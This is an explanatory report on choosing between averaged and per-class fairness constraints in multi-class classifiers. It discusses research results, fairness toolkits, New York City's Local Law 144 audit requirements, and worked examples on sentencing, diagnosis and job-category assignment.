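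The paper reports its results as curves of accuracy against disparity, without a table of values. Its method, which limits the gap for every class, usually gave the best trade-off among the post-processing methods, especially on multi-class problems. Accuracy fell faster as the allowed gap approached zero. When the allowed gap was already very small, tightening it further reduced disparity in the sample used for post-processing but did not always reduce it for new people.

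Xian and Zhao attribute this partly to sampling error and partly to errors in predicting people's groups. Correcting the predicted probabilities on labelled data before post-processing often improved fairness or accuracy, but not consistently.

Xian and Zhao also tried adversarial training, which penalises a model if a second network can work out people's gender from its internal features. This allows a rough comparison of separate limits for every class with one general penalty. Methods that build fairness into training could reach higher accuracy, but in most cases they could not reach disparities as low as post-processing did, particularly with many classes. Xian and Zhao attribute the higher disparities to the instability of adversarial training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of limiting every class.

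The plotted disparity for BiasBios is also hard to interpret for any one occupation, because Xian and Zhao used the root mean square of the gaps to make small improvements visible. If only one of the 28 occupations had a recall gap, a root mean square of 0.02 would mean a gap of about 0.11. For equalized odds, which has 784 rates to compare, the same value could come from a single gap of 0.56. The curves therefore show typical disparities better than the worst ones.

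### Whether more classes cost more accuracy

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary only the number of classes, or to compare averaged and per-class constraints on the same model. Zhang and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the theory of the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in multi-class problems is still limited. Their own experiment on face photographs comes close to isolating the effect of the number of classes, but the number of groups increased at the same time.

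*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* gives a theoretical reason to doubt that the number of classes matters by itself. For equalized odds, the paper derives a limit on how much disparity can differ between training data and new people, and the number of classes does not appear in it. The limit uses total variation, a summary over all the classes, so it does not guarantee that the estimate for each class will be equally reliable. It also does not cover accuracy.

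Other evidence suggests that the kind of constraint matters as well as the number. On COMPAS and US income data, *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) imposed four fairness criteria at once, including statistical parity and equal opportunity, with a tolerance of 0.05 for each criterion. Even the oracle, an idealised benchmark, lost accuracy, which the paper contrasts with simpler settings that have fewer constraints. But these criteria can conflict with one another, unlike limits on the rates of different classes, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of having more classes.

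A researcher could test the effect of class count more cleanly on BiasBios by merging its 28 occupations into 14, then seven, then three, while keeping the same people and the same two groups. Accuracy rises when classes merge, so each constrained model would need to be compared with an unconstrained model using the same classes. Repeating the test with smaller samples would separate the effect of class count from that of scarce data. Training each model under both averaged and per-class constraints, and measuring the gap between groups in every class each time, would also supply the comparison missing from the COMPAS experiment.

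## How practitioners choose between the two

There seems to be no survey or interview study of how developers choose between averaged and per-class constraints. The available evidence is indirect and comes from the choices researchers have explained in papers, the options available in software, and the figures regulators require companies to report.

### Choices that researchers have documented

*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* gives explicit reasons for its choice. The study concerns commercial language models whose internals developers can't see. The team split 90,000 biographies from BiasBios into 20,000 for training, 20,000 for selecting models and 50,000 for testing. They prompted each model twice per biography, once for the person's occupation and once for their sex. A logistic regression turned the answer probabilities into 56 calibrated probabilities, one for each combination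 of sex and occupation, which became the inputs to a fairness method.

The team used LinearPost, one of the fairness methods, to equalise recall for each occupation instead of the whole confusion matrix. This cut the constraints from 1,512 to 56, which saved a lot of time because the team had to solve 525 linear programs, one for each combination of 15 tolerances, five random seeds and seven pairings of language model and input type. If running time is proportional to the number of people, Xian and Zhao's timings imply a total of about two hours for equal recall and about six days for full equalized odds.

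The other reason was that recall gaps dominated the unfairness. The most accurate classifier had a gap of 0.49 in at least one entry of the confusion matrix, while its largest gap in class rates was 0.09. However, this was before adjustment, and once recall is equal, the largest gap may be in a particular kind of error. The team still measured every entry of the matrix in testing, so any new gap would have counted against the adjusted model. They did not run LinearPost with full equalized odds, so the shortcut's effect on the remaining disparity is unknown.

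The team scored each method by how much more accurate it was than always predicting the most common occupation. They averaged this margin over a range of disparities, giving more weight to small ones. Across the study's five data sets, the fairness methods generally scored higher than randomly mixing an unconstrained model with a constant one. More capable language models also tended to score higher. The scores help compare methods but don't show which occupations still had gaps.

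The team also tested MinDiff on the same biographies. For equalized odds, it measures how differently the model's probabilities are distributed for men and women in each true occupation, then adds the average of these 28 distances to the training loss. The distances are never negative, so they can't cancel. MinDiff therefore uses an unsigned summary with a single weight to tune. It also trains a different kind of model from LinearPost, so comparing their scores would not isolate the effect of separate limits.

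Boubekraoui and colleagues constrain every class because many problems have no single favourable class. Following earlier work, they still list a "positive" label for each data set, but these labels can be arbitrary. In the wine quality data, the positive label is 6, described as high quality, although some wines are rated 7.

To help users choose between versions of their method, they combine prediction quality and fairness in one score:

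α × F1 + (1 − α) × (1 − average disparity)

F1 combines precision and recall, averaged over the classes, and α is the weight the user gives to prediction quality. Averaged over the seven multi-class data sets, the version with statistical parity limits scored better than the unconstrained model until α reached about 0.83. The two scores are equal at that point, which means the constraints lowered F1 by about 0.2 points for each point of disparity they removed. The equalized odds version scored better than the unconstrained model until α was close to 1. An average can hide differences between data sets, so a user with a specific problem should calculate the score on their own data.

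The paper's practical advice depends more on the type of model than on the number of constraints. For logistic regression with up to four classes, it says its method can even improve predictions. For random forests, it suggests resampling the training data with DEMV if the user can change the data.

### What software makes easy

Toolkits are better at measuring disparities in each class than at limiting them. According to Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions*, which lists releases up to June 2026, MetricFrame can calculate any multi-class metric separately for each group. For multi-class mitigation, the page names only "bounded group loss", which keeps each group's average loss below a limit. This takes one constraint per group, regardless of the number of classes. Because the loss is averaged over classes, low errors in one class can offset high errors in another.

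Users can also hide class gaps by accident when measuring. An example in Fairlearn's *MetricFrame* calculates a confusion matrix and the mean recall over three classes for each of four groups. The matrices give these recalls:

| Group | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Mean recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.354 | 0.227 | 0.383 | 0.321 |
| b | 0.360 | 0.364 | 0.286 | 0.336 |
| c | 0.250 | 0.387 | 0.349 | 0.329 |
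| d | 0.286 | 0.292 | 0.330 | 0.303 |
| Largest gap | 0.110 | 0.160 | 0.097 | 0.034 |

The largest gap in mean recall is 0.034, while the gap for class 1 is 0.160. The example uses random labels, so these gaps are due to chance. Each recall is calculated from 65 to 98 people. Fairlearn's function for finding the worst-off group doesn't work on whole matrices, but a developer can supply a separate recall function for each class instead.

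AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), a toolkit originally developed by IBM researchers, has a data format for two-class problems that marks one label as favourable and the other as unfavourable. A developer with three sentence bands would have to merge two of them to use it. The toolkit's more general format accepts other labels but supports probability scores only for binary labels or for classes split into separate yes-or-no columns.

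Holistic AI, a company that publishes an open-source fairness library, describes a multi-class statistical parity metric in *Multi-Class Classification*. For each pair of groups, the metric first takes the mean absolute difference over the classes. The choice of "mean" or "max" then applies across pairs of groups, so "max" does not return the largest class gap. The printed formulas show only one rate per group, so users should check the code before relying on this description.

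According to the documentation, values below 0.1 are fair, but this threshold makes little sense when there are many classes. The absolute gaps in class rates add up to at most 2, so with 28 classes their mean is at most 2/28, or about 0.07. If the metric works as described, every 28-class model counts as fair, including one that never predicts the same occupation for a man and a woman. The library's metric for recall gaps doesn't have this limit, but a recall gap of 1 in two occupations and zero in the other 26 would also give a mean of about 0.07.

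Developers who want to apply a fairness limit to every class can use research code, such as Boubekraoui and colleagues' public extension of Fairlearn, or adapt a two-class tool. *A Reduction to Binary Approach for Debiasing Multiclass Datasets*, by Alabdulmohsin, Schrouff and Koyejo, turns statistical parity for several classes into a sequence of two-class tasks. In the paper's experiments, this could improve on correcting each label independently, where the corrections can conflict because every person must receive exactly one class.

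Some developers simplify the problem by merging classes before training. The MLJAR software tutorial *Fairness aware AutoML on multiclass classification task* reduces seven levels of cannabis use to three. One merged class covers everyone who used cannabis in the past year, so developers can't tell from the trained model whether it treats daily and occasional users differently.

### What New York City requires

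Legal reporting rules can require class-by-class figures even if the developer trained the model with an averaged constraint. New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The detailed rule took effect on July 5, 2023, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page.

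The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) contains the full text. It uses "category" for a demographic group and "group" for a class, such as a leadership style. If a tool sorts candidates into classes, the auditor must calculate two figures for every demographic group and every class:

- the selection rate, which is the share of the demographic group that the tool places in the class
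- the impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the highest rate for any demographic group

The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios for each class by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The rule's worked example has 23 demographic groups in total, so a tool that sorts people into four leadership styles would need 92 selection rates and 92 impact ratios. An average over the four styles would not meet the requirement.

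An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for a demographic group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and still report the group's size and selection rate. There is no similar exemption for rare classes. A single selection can change a small group's ratio substantially. In the worked example, the lowest impact ratio is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to about 0.90.

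Employers must publish a summary with the rates, ratios and number of applicants, and keep it online for at least six months after they last use the tool. The rule requires disclosure but sets no minimum impact ratio. The ratios don't measure whether the tool's classifications are correct, so they can be low even when recall is equal across groups.

The four-fifths benchmark for impact ratios is especially strict for rare classes. If the highest group rate for a class is 40%, a ratio of 0.8 allows a gap of eight percentage points, but if the highest rate is 2%, the same ratio allows a gap of only 0.4 points. A model could meet a tolerance of 0.02 in the rarer class while placing nobody from one group in it, which gives an impact ratio of zero. Developers who have to publish these ratios may therefore want tolerances proportional to each class's rate.

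For tools that score candidates, the auditor instead compares the share of each demographic group that scores above the median. This reduces the scores to two classes and can hide differences within each half. If half of each group scores above the median, the impact ratio is 1, even if those candidates all score 60 in one group and 95 in the other. An employer who interviews only candidates above 90 would then interview nobody from the first group. Holistic AI warned of a related problem in its public comment on the draft rule: scores clustered around two values could make the metric misleading.

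### Four considerations

A developer can first check whether the classes are ordered. If they are, and the distances between them are meaningful, the effect on the mean outcome is worth limiting. Otherwise, a signed average depends on an arbitrary numbering of the classes, so the developer should choose between per-class constraints and an unsigned summary.

Even for ordered classes, a limit on the mean works better as an addition to per-class constraints than as a replacement. Small gaps that move the mean in the same direction can add up. Suppose there are ten bands, and group B's rate is five percentage points lower in each of the bottom five and five points higher in each of the top five. Every class meets a tolerance of 0.05, but group B's mean is 1.25 bands higher. A limit on the mean would catch this shift, but per-class constraints are still needed to catch gaps that leave the mean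 unchanged.

If a few classes account for most of the harm, the developer can give them strict tolerances. Leaving the other classes without a limit is risky for class rates. If five of 28 classes have a tolerance of 0.02, the gaps in the other 23 must sum to between −0.10 and +0.10, but two of those gaps could still be +0.40 and −0.40. A loose limit on the remaining classes prevents this and adds little computation. Schröder and colleagues allow a separate tolerance for each effect, which suits this approach better than the single tolerance Zhang and colleagues apply to every class and group.

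Developers should count the people in each combination of class and group, because a tolerance smaller than the sampling error makes the model fit noise. If a class is rare, they can collect more data, loosen the tolerance, or report the gap between groups without constraining it. Merging the class with another should be a last resort if the distinction between them affects how people are treated.

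The developer needs to know whether anyone will require class-by-class evidence. If a regulator or customer asks for selection rates, the developer should calculate them during development, even if the training constraint concerns recall. If nobody asks, publishing every class's gap is still sensible because the gaps can be calculated from the predictions the model already makes.

For these reasons, developers often constrain a summary of the absolute gaps, or only the most harmful classes, but report every class. The summary must suit the number of classes, because when there are many, a mean can allow a much larger gap in one class than a maximum with the same tolerance. For each class, the report should give the number of people, both groups' rates and a confidence interval, all calculated from data not used in training. If the gap in one class is unacceptable, the developer can add a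 separate limit for that class and retrain the model.

### Sentence bands

With three sentence bands, limiting the direct, indirect and spurious effects in each band takes nine constraints instead of three. Nine is still manageable, so there is little reason to rely on an average. Schröder and colleagues' example suggests starting with the direct effect of race, since a sentence may depend on the type of offence but should not depend on the defendant's race. Setting the limit on the indirect effect requires judging which parts of a defendant's record are legitimate grounds for a longer sentence.

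The long band carries the most harm, so it could have the strictest tolerance. A limit on the difference in mean sentences is also useful. With typical sentences of 2, 4 and 12 months, gaps of −0.05, 0 and +0.05 meet a per-class tolerance of 0.05 but add half a month to group B's mean sentence. A court that finds this too large could set the limit at, say, a quarter of a month.

With many narrow bands, the developer could instead limit the gap between groups in the share of people at or above each band. In the ten-band example, this gap reaches 0.25 at the sixth band, so the model would fail at a tolerance of 0.05. This approach needs one fewer constraint than there are bands, and it uses the bands' order without assigning them numbers.

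### Medical diagnoses

Diagnoses usually have no meaningful order, and a missed cancer does far more harm than a missed cold. Because some diseases are more common in one group, recall is a better target than statistical parity.

If five of 28 diagnoses are dangerous to miss, the developer could limit the recall gap for those five and report the gaps for all 28. Recall gaps don't add up to zero, so limiting five of them doesn't necessarily create offsetting gaps in the other diagnoses. However, the model could raise one group's recall by giving the diagnosis to more healthy people in that group. Limiting the gap in false alarms for the same five diagnoses would limit how far it could do this, making ten limits for each pair of groups.

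Requiring equal recall can also make care worse. If a model finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another, lowering the first group's recall to 70% satisfies the constraint but helps nobody. The developer should also set a minimum recall for each dangerous diagnosis in each group. Fairlearn's bounded group loss has a similar aim, but it limits each group's average loss over all diagnoses, so good performance on common minor illnesses could hide missed cancers.

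A very rare disease may have too few confirmed cases for a recall constraint to be useful. Doctors should then know that the model's fairness for that disease is uncertain, and a hospital might send all suspected cases to a specialist.

### Job-category assignment

When a tool sorts candidates into 28 occupations, the occupations have no natural order to average over, and which assignments are harmful depends on the job a candidate wants, so per-class constraints on recall are a good starting point. They limit how much more often the tool recognises qualified men than equally qualified women, and LinearPost can apply them quickly.

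If an employer in New York City uses the tool to screen candidates, the auditor will also need the selection rates and impact ratios for every occupation. The ratios can be low even if the tool is accurate. If 8% of female candidates and 1% of male candidates are nurses, a perfect classifier gives men an impact ratio of 0.125 for nursing. Forcing the rates to match would mean misclassifying people, so the employer would do better to publish the recall figures too and explain the difference.

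Two groups can have equal recall for an occupation and still be misclassified into different occupations. The developer could also equalise, across groups, the rates of the ten errors that harm candidates most, such as labelling a surgeon as a nurse. With two groups, this adds only 20 constraints to LinearPost's 56. The developer can loosen the tolerance for occupations with too few people to support a strict one, but should still publish the numbers.
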